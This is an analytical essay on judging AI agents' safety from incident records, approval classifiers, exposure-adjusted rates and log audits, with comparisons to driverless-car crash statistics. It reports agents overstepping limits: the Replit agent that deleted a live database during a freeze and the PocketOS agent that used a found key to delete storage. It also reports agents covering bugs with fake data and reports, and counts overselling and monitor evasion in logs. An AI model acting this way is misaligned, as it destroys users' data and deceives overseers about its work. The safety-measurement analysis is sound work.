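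Some of this is due to time pressure. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Expertise does not fully solve the problem. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent that leaned towards one of two defensible options, chosen at random, in each of several analytical decisions. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time. Because both options were defensible, this measures deference rather than missed errors, but it suggests that having a person involved can make less difference than one might expect.

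Auto mode replaces the human reviewer with a classifier, a model that uses the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions to judge whether the user has authorised those actions. Auto mode lets some routine actions through unchecked, including edits to files in the user's project. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, which were dangerous things agents had tried to do beyond their instructions, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

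With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be quite different from the published 17%. That rate corresponds to about 9 misses, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. This range is approximate because the published rates may be averages over several runs, as the 6.6% miss rate for the classifier's first stage does not correspond to a whole number of cases. Ten times as many cases with the same proportion of misses would narrow the interval to about 14% to 21%.

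A larger sample would not correct for how the cases were found. All 52 came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used this test set to guide the design and tuning of the system, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figure to a different workload and do not regard the two results as contradictory.

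These numbers affect how much evidence of safety a clean record provides. The table reuses the earlier example of a careful and an error-prone agent and changes only the share of harmful attempts that safeguards stop.

| Share of harmful attempts stopped | Chance that the error-prone agent has a clean record | How strongly a clean record favours the careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (auto mode, best case in the interval) | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
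| 90% (original example) | 61% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 83% (auto mode, Anthropic's estimate) | 43% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 70% (auto mode, worst case in the interval) | 22% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 13.6% (paid testers) | 1.3% | 72 to 1 |

A clean record under careless reviewers is therefore much stronger evidence that the agent is safe than the same record under careful ones, as long as dangerous opportunities arose and people noticed any harms. A manager who learns that reviewers approved everything would have reason to be alarmed, but should also think better of the agent. The record is less reassuring if those reviewers were also responsible for noticing harm, because they may have missed it.

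The safeguards are harder to compare in real sessions. In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the result from the paid testers, but the figures cover only flagged sessions, and users chose their own mode. If many users switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, as the engineer at Gusto does, manual approval will look worse than it is.

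### Why clean experience is so convincing

People tend to pay too little attention to rare disasters they know only from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others learned them by clicking two buttons for as long as they liked, with each button drawing outcomes from one of the gambles. They then made a single choice for real money.

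In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of the 25 who learned by clicking. Twelve of those 25 had seen the large loss less often than its true odds would predict. All twelve took the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did.

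Small samples explain much of this. The median student drew 15 outcomes per problem, or about 7 from each gamble, and someone who draws 7 times from the risky one has a 48% chance of never losing 32. Across all six problems, 78% of the students who learned by clicking saw the rare event less often than expected. Similarly, if an agent does serious damage in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, someone who has used it 100 times has a 90% chance of never having seen it.

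Researchers have found the same gap many times since, but they disagree about its cause. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) explain that Fox and Hadar attributed the gap to sampling error, with people making reasonable judgements from samples that happen to contain too few rare events. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is not the whole cause. There is also a hint of this in the original experiment, where the second half of a student's draws predicted the final choice better than the first half did (75% against 59%). If sampling error were the whole cause, pooling many users' records would solve the problem. If people also discount rare events that they have seen, a manager with the complete record may still need someone to state the rate and the likely harm in plain figures.

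Near misses can encourage people to take more risk. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and differently after a failure, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure. In a second set of studies, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people without it. In one of these experiments, both groups read the same data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. The near misses seem to have made people feel safer without necessarily changing how likely they thought failure was.

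Later studies support the wider idea that people judge decisions by their outcomes. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, successfully replicated a well-known 1988 experiment on this bias in a preregistered study. *Replication: Do coaches stick with what barely worked?* (2023) confirmed an earlier finding that professional basketball coaches change their starting line-up more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins, although luck can easily decide either. Neither study directly repeats Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, and near misses do not always reassure people. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, cites a study of South Carolina residents in 1996 that found no sign that being missed by one hurricane had made them ignore the next. In later work quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015),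 Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur.

Companies that use agents have to interpret near misses too. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 have included an action that auto mode blocked, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. If the blocks were correct, they support that claim, but they are also evidence that agents often try to do things they should not. Many could also be false alarms. In Anthropic's March test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Somebody has to review the blocked actions to know which explanation is right.

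An incident-free record can also mislead specialists. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, gave an agent access to a real inbox after it had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, and it began deleting emails.

### Could agents handle more autonomy?

Anthropic draws a more optimistic conclusion from its February data, which is that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It calls this a "deployment overhang". From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, though one would expect jumps at each model release if better models were the only cause. This suggests that users were gradually giving more latitude to models that could already use it.

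Anthropic's internal figures are stronger evidence for the optimistic case. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If weak agents had relied on those interventions, we would expect the success rate to fall when people intervened less. The studies of human approval also support the optimistic case. If reviewers stop only a small share of dangerous commands, asking them to approve every action takes a lot of time and adds little protection. Anthropic argues that it matters more for people to be able to intervene when necessary, which seems right.

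Most of this evidence is about capability, however. Claude judged the internal sessions by whether they achieved what the user wanted, and an agent can finish a task while also deleting something it should have left alone. The fall in interventions is hard to interpret without knowing why people intervened. In a separate sample of Claude Code sessions, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours about 50% of the time. METR measured this in an idealised setting where mistakes had no real consequences. A 50% success rate may be very useful for writing code that somebody will test, but it would be a poor reason to give an agent control of a live database.

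The auto mode report separates honest mistakes, such as thinking a shared resource is only for testing, from overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would allow. A more capable model should make fewer honest mistakes, but it might not be less overeager, and it may be better at finding ways around an obstacle. The other two causes of harm in the report are attackers' instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and an agent pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said in March it did not see in practice. Success on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about either of these.

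Evidence about safety has to come from what agents do when they could cause harm. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete them from the shared copy of a project. In a later case, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips, before auto mode flagged the commands. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. All of these agents were capable enough to do valuable work.

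*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers use data on agents' demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. That is good advice if the data include how agents behave when they have an opportunity to cause harm. A rising task completion rate would not be enough. Neither would a list of harmful attempts like Anthropic's, because the list omits how often an agent had a similar opportunity and did nothing wrong.

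## Measuring incidents against exposure

Interpreting a count of incidents requires knowing how much activity produced it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, points out that its crashes can seem to be increasing while its crash rate falls, because its cars are driving more miles. AI agents have no unit of activity as obvious as the mile, and different choices of unit can lead to opposite conclusions.

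In this invented example, two teams at a company use the same agent. For both teams, it causes an incident in 5% of the situations where it could cause one. The web team gives it many short jobs full of small edits, while the data team gives it long, slow jobs with fewer steps.

| Denominator | Incidents, web team | Incidents, data team | Where the agent looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 per 10 | 4 per 100 | Web team, by 5 times |
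| Sessions | 2 per 2,000 | 4 per 1,000 | Data team, by 4 times |
| Hours | 2 per 400 | 4 per 2,000 | Web team, by 2.5 times |
| Tool calls | 2 per 100,000 | 4 per 20,000 | Data team, by 10 times |
| Irreversible actions | 2 per 200 | 4 per 800 | Web team, by 2 times |
| Dangerous opportunities | 2 per 40 | 4 per 80 | Neither |

A company may need incidents per user to estimate how many customers it will have to compensate, but that rate depends on how much each person uses the agent. Incidents per session are hard to compare because a session can be a one-line edit or a whole night's work. Incidents per hour depend on the agent's speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode that makes one of its models produce output 2.5 times as quickly, so an agent using it could do the same work with the same mistakes and have up to 2.5 times as many incidents per hour.

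Tool calls are easy to count, and Anthropic used them in its February study partly because it cannot reliably group the requests from other companies' agents into sessions. But a single call can make one small edit or run a script that deletes a thousand files. An agent that rereads every file before editing it will also have a lower incident rate per call than one that doesn't, even if both cause the same amount of damage.

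Irreversible actions are a better denominator, though still imperfect. Sending an email to a customer is irreversible and usually harmless, while a reversible change to a setting can take a shop offline for a day. A bigger problem is that an agent's caution shrinks the denominator. Suppose two agents each meet 100 situations where deleting the wrong files would do serious harm. One asks the user first in 90 of them and deletes files in the other 10, once wrongly. The other deletes files in all 100, five times wrongly. Per irreversible action, the cautious agent's error rate is twice as high (10% against 5%), although it made one fifth as many wrong deletions. Per dangerous situation, its rate is 1% against 5%.

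Agents sometimes stop to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. A good denominator for an incident rate therefore has to include the times when an agent could have done harm but asked a question instead.

### What to log

Counting dangerous opportunities requires much more detailed records than counting sessions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe such records for a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. For each decision, the log holds the software version, the inputs, tags for the driving conditions and what the monitor decided. Reviewers then use a rule fixed in advance to work out what the monitor should have decided.

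If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre, the outcome usually shows whether it was right to do so. If it intervened, reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. In the paper's made-up example, 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed ones. The two misses are only 0.004% of all decisions, but if just 100 decisions had called for an intervention, the monitor would have missed 2% of those.

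An equivalent log for an AI agent would need to record the agent's version, its permissions at the time, the state of whatever it was working on, every action it proposed (including those that a person or a safeguard blocked), and the outcome. It would also need to include situations where the agent asked a question or did nothing. Reviewers should decide whether a situation was dangerous before they see what the agent did. Otherwise they may notice the danger only when something went wrong, which would undercount the dangerous situations the agent handled safely and make it look worse than it is.

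Missing detail can also make a system look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad show that when a log records failures but not their type, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

### Comparing agents that do different work

Even with a sensible denominator, an agent that does harder work will tend to have a higher incident rate. The usual remedy is to divide the work into groups, or strata, and calculate a rate for each. Here are two invented agents with 100,000 actions each.

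| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes actions | 10 incidents in 99,000 (0.010%) | 2 in 50,000 (0.004%) |
| High-stakes actions | 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) | 100 in 50,000 (0.2%) |
| All actions | 15 in 100,000 (0.015%) | 102 in 100,000 (0.102%) |

X's incident rate is about 2.5 times Y's for both low-stakes and high-stakes actions. Y's overall rate is still about seven times X's, because half of Y's actions are high-stakes, compared with 1% of X's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

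To compare the agents with a single number, an analyst can ask what rate each would have if both did the same mix of work. This is direct standardisation:

> standardised rate = sum over groups of (share of the chosen mix) × (the agent's rate in that group)

On an even mix of low and high stakes, the results are

> X: 0.5 × 0.010% + 0.5 × 0.5% ≈ 0.26%
>
> Y: 0.5 × 0.004% + 0.5 × 0.2% ≈ 0.10%

On X's mix of actions, which is 99% low-stakes, X's incident rate is 0.015% and Y's would be about 0.006%. A decision about permissions should be based on the mix the agent will meet after the change. If the company wants to hand over work that is half high-stakes, X's expected rate rises from 0.015% to 0.26%, or about 17 times as many incidents per action.

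The forecast for X is also much less certain than its overall record suggests, because nearly all of the forecast comes from five incidents. An exact 95% confidence interval for X's high-stakes rate is about 0.16% to 1.2%, which includes Y's rate of 0.2%. The data therefore do not firmly establish that Y is safer, though they show that the sevenfold difference in the totals was no reason to prefer X.

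Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found a real case in which a large total hid a weak group. They tested an image-recognition model on street scenes containing 24,650 people. It detected 65% of them overall, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Although the pooled figure was statistically very precise, it would have been a poor guide for driving in fog.

Putting cases in the wrong group can hide a weakness too. When Herd and colleagues moved results from clear daytime scenes into the foggy group, the model appeared to perform better in fog. The same kind of error could distort Agent X's incident rate. If a classifier wrongly labelled 1% of its low-stakes actions as high-stakes, the high-stakes group would gain 990 mostly harmless actions, and that group's incident rate would fall by about half.

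The groups may also be too broad. Deleting a spare copy of a customer list and deleting the only copy could both count as high-stakes. Finer groups help until they contain too few cases to be useful. Analysts may then turn to other methods, such as weighting each task by how likely it was to receive a permission.

### The example of driverless cars

Automated driving has the most developed practice of measuring incidents against exposure. US companies must report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

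The independent study with the most recent data is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's figures) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
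| Any reported injury (Waymo's figures) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo's figures) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious enough to report to police (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |

The intervals for Waymo's own figures are approximate, calculated from its published reductions with the human rates treated as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected at human rates. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

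Much of the work in these studies is making crash counts for the companies' cars and human drivers comparable. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. So Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of them to the police, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos. They compared these with police-reported human crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, which driverless Waymos did not use at the time.

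The units have to match as well. According to figures quoted by Waymo, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would look more than 70% worse if its rate were compared with the 1.9 crashes per million miles. The same mistake is possible with teams of agents if one record counts incidents and another counts the agents involved.

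Breaking crashes down by type shows more clearly what has improved. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other cars 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. They were rear-ended 40% less often, although the uncertainty interval for that figure barely includes no difference. In Waymo's newer data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, and rear-end injury crashes between vehicles are down 48%.

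### Adjusting for location

Human crash rates vary from place to place. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that drivers on surface streets in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. A fleet that matched the national average would look good compared with human drivers in Memphis and bad compared with those in Boston. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech quoted by Waymo (2026), argues that a meaningful assessment has to account for differences between regions, types of road and times of day.

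Sometimes the adjustment changes little. The human rate of 4.06 in the study by Teoh and colleagues is an average of the rates in four urban areas, weighted by how much people drive in each. Weighting them by Waymo's miles instead gives about 3.84, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers goes from 68% to 67%.

Finer adjustments within a city can matter much more. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo uses 6.71. Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that correction, its benchmark would be about 4.6.

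Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, although the studies also cover different years. Waymo follows the direct standardisation method in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), which weights the human crash rate in each small area by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Dense districts generally have more crashes per mile, so a fleet that drives mostly downtown is compared with a higher human crash rate. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while the rates from Teoh and colleagues imply about 76%. For all police-reportable crashes there, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%. Both studies find lower crash rates for Waymo than for human drivers, but the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark.

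Dividing crash data into smaller groups can leave too few crashes or miles to estimate a reliable rate. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles. Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, partly because separating them would leave too few miles for each. Its figures therefore describe the fleet's past performance across versions, and the company uses a separate process to decide whether a new version is safe to release.

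### When mileage is missing

Most companies do not publish enough mileage for such comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS), therefore uses quasi-induced exposure, which treats the number of times a car is hit from behind as a proxy for how much it drives. Among human drivers, every two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that is hit, so the ratio of hitting to being hit is 1. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found a ratio of 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.23.

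The method would mislead if automated cars braked so abruptly that others often ran into them. The mileage data allow a rough check. Teoh and colleagues counted 2 crashes in which a Waymo hit the car in front and 13 in which it was hit, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, Waymos hit the car in front at 0.09 times the human rate. The ratio was fairly close to this per-mile figure, but it slightly understated Waymo's advantage because Waymos are also hit less often. The method still cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often overall.

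For years, California required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, which are occasions when control passes from the car to the human driver. Disengagements worked badly as a substitute measure of safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that trends in disengagements are useful for planning but should not be the direct basis for decisions about safety.

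Disengagement rates, which measure how often test drivers take over from a self-driving car, can mislead about safety. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. A company can lower its rate by choosing easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which could make testing more dangerous. Most disengagements may also have nothing to do with the rare failures that kill people. Disengagements would be more informative if someone reconstructed each one to see whether the car would have crashed had the driver not taken over.

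Interruptions and rejected permission prompts share this weakness as measures of an AI agent's safety, because they also depend on how closely people are watching.

### Remaining differences

Critics of the driverless comparisons fairly object that the driving is limited. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues found that 48% of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although police data gave no speed limit for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. They had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not adjust for the difference.

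Driverless cars are also often empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. In Jang's data on the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Excluding empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, closing about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

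Some differences in driving conditions may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, about 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving then, a benchmark that ignores the time of day understates how often humans would crash under the same conditions.

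People also disagree about which human drivers to use as the baseline. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline but say that beating it does not make a car "safe". In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, using drivers of newer cars as the baseline made little difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

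Together, these objections could change the estimated size of Waymo's advantage, but they seem unlikely to eliminate it on the streets where its cars already drive. They are much more serious for anyone who applies the results to a snowy city or a freeway.

### Situations with no exposure

Standardisation can only reweight data from situations a system has already encountered. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* calculates how often human drivers crash on freeways, but a comparison also needs Waymo's freeway crash rate. Waymo has driven few freeway miles, and reweighting its crashes on city streets cannot provide that rate.

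Some methods produce an estimate even with little or no data. In the tests by Herd and colleagues, only one truck appeared on a foggy night, and the model missed it. The method put the chance of detecting such a truck at 33%, because it started by assuming 50% and lowered the estimate after the one miss. With no trucks at all, the estimate would have stayed at 50%. The researchers sensibly report the uncertainty alongside the estimate and say the case needs more testing.

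Suppose the company wants agent Y to keep its present mix for 90% of its work and spend the other 10% on live databases, where it has never worked. The familiar work contributes about 0.09 percentage points to the expected incident rate. The new work could add anywhere from 0 to 10 percentage points. If an analyst's software drops the database work because it has no data and rescales the remaining weights, it will calculate a rate of 0.10%, the same as for Y's present mix.

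## Incident reports and audits of agent logs

Even with the right measure of exposure, an incident rate will be too low if some harm is never counted. Public reports miss more harm than a company's own records do, because someone also has to be willing to disclose it.

### From a harmful attempt to a public report

The invented numbers below illustrate how quickly cases can drop out between an attempt and a report that others can learn from.

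| What happens | Cases that drop out | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make harmful attempts | none | 10,000 |
| Safeguards or luck stop 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Nobody notices half of the harms | 500 | 500 |
| Those affected keep 95% of the noticed harms private | 475 | 25 |
| 80% of the public accounts omit permissions and safeguards | 20 | 5 |

One attempt in 2,000 leads to a useful report. If safeguards stopped 99% of attempts and nothing else changed, the expected number of useful reports would be 0.5, so a search would most likely find none.

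Stopped attempts are the largest group and probably the least likely to become public. Few people would write a news story about a command that auto mode blocked. Harm can also go unnoticed when people rely on an agent's own account of its work. And companies that notice harm have reasons to keep quiet, since admitting it can drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit.

When a case becomes public, the account often lacks the details that matter for deciding an agent's permissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of events involving AI agents. In 390 of them, the sources gave no information about whether any safeguard had worked. The agent's tool access is listed as "unknown" in all 487.

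Few laws require anyone to report such cases. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems. Those obligations were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups. The Act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents, but those companies may never hear about a customer's deleted database.

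California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers have 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls (National Law Review). A deleted customer database would not normally qualify. The reports are confidential, according to Cal OES. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year (McGuireWoods, 2025), but this is unlikely to help a manager decide about a particular agent.

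### What the Agent Incident Registry can show

To build the registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They required a retrievable source and an exact supporting quotation for each record, and set aside 52 leads that lacked such a source.

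One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked every record. The second person could see the existing labels, so nobody measured how often two people would agree independently. The authors disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

Most of the records (285) describe security research, in which researchers reported a flaw to a vendor or demonstrated an attack. Only 5 of these involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. The other 202 records describe attacks in real use or accidents with no attacker, and 179 of them involved realised harm.

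In 336 records, a system built on generative AI took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. The share rises to 31% without the records from one prolific security research website, and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources. These figures don't measure how often agents' mistakes do harm, or what share of deployed agents cause it.

Realised harm appears in 8% of the records for agents that needed approval and 54% of those for fully autonomous agents. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence for keeping permissions narrow. The table splits the 336 records by how they arose.

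| How independently the agent acted | Harm in attacks and accidents | Harm in security research | Harm in all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 | 7 of 83 (8%) |
| Needed approval | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 | 40 of 169 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Attacks and accidents usually involve harm, which is often why they were reported, while research demonstrations hardly ever do. Attacks and accidents make up only 8% of the records for agents that needed approval, compared with 56% for fully autonomous agents, so the overall shares of records with harm mostly reflect how the cases came to light. If researchers had published half as many demonstrations against agents that needed approval, the share of those agents' records with harm would have risen from 8% to about 15%, with no change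 in the agents' safety.

Kumar and colleagues also applied direct standardisation to all 487 records, giving every level of autonomy the same mix of attacks, accidents and research. The shares were then 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated agents, 34% for semi-autonomous ones and 45% for fully autonomous ones, and most of the pattern disappeared. But some of the approval-gated figures rest on only one or two records, so this does not show that autonomy makes no difference.

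A larger registry would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how much work each kind of agent did. The registry has 32 records with harm for fully autonomous agents and 2 for approval-gated ones. If the fully autonomous agents did 20 times as much work, they caused less reported harm per task than the approval-gated ones. The autonomy labels further complicate the comparison, because the authors labelled each case by the most independent action the agent took in it, so an agent that got around an approval step could count as semi-autonomous. The registry also leaves out most cases in which approval worked because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, "controls that hold are seldom reported".

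For these reasons, they decline to estimate any failure rate or any effect of autonomy. NASA likewise says its voluntary system for reporting aviation problems cannot be used to estimate how common those problems are. The registry is still useful as a list of things that can go wrong. It has 92 accidents without an attacker, including cases where agents ran destructive commands or published material nobody had asked them to publish. A manager could go through those cases and check whether the company's own agent has the access to do the same.

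### Two agents with more access than protection

In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app it was building with Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had spent nine days on the app. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and says he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it with Replit's rollback feature.

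According to SaaStr's account, the biggest problem was that the app's development version used the same database as the live one, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The freeze was only an instruction, and Replit had no way to enforce it. After the deletion, Replit began separating development and live databases automatically and announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

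On the seventh day Lemkin was still delighted with the product. His record of incidents up to then contained no sign that the databases were shared, and checking the app's settings would have been a much better way to find out. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin complaining on the eighth day, before the deletion by his account, that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misled him about a test. This behaviour might not have counted as an incident, but it was a good reason to stop trusting the agent's reports and to check what it could access.

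The PocketOS agent had less reason to touch live data, since it was working in a test environment. Crane, the company's founder, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the digital key the agent found had been made for managing web addresses. Crane did not know that the key could also delete storage. Abdelwahab presents the side of the host, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a key's powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that Railway's process did not make the choice obvious.

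Customers who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. A key that could only manage web addresses would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo. Railway has since added that delay to the programming interface.

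A clean record from PocketOS's test environment would not have revealed either gap, but checking what each stored key could do would have exposed the danger before an incident. Crane mentions no earlier warning signs from the agent at PocketOS, but lists complaints from other users of Cursor, the coding tool it ran in, including one whose agent ran commands after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". Crane gathered these reports after losing the data, and they do not establish how often this happens, but they do show that written instructions are less reliable than limiting what a key can do.

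Both cases became public because the founders wrote about them on X. Crane's post also shows how early reports can leave errors in incident databases. He wrote it before Railway had recovered the data. At the time, PocketOS was using a three-month-old backup, and he was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The data was back by 30 April, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss". Anyone grading severity from that entry would overestimate the lasting damage, though not the disruption.

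### Counting misbehaviour in logs

Without waiting for harm to occur, a company can search its agents' logs for harmful attempts and other misbehaviour, such as false claims about finished work. Researchers tried this on 8,600 real coding sessions from their own internal use and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers.

They looked for overselling, where the agent gives a misleading account of its work, and monitor evasion, where it weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. They counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. If the ticket company's agent evaded monitoring at the same rate, about 190 of its 10,000 sessions would include a severe case, and the company could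 still have an incident-free record.

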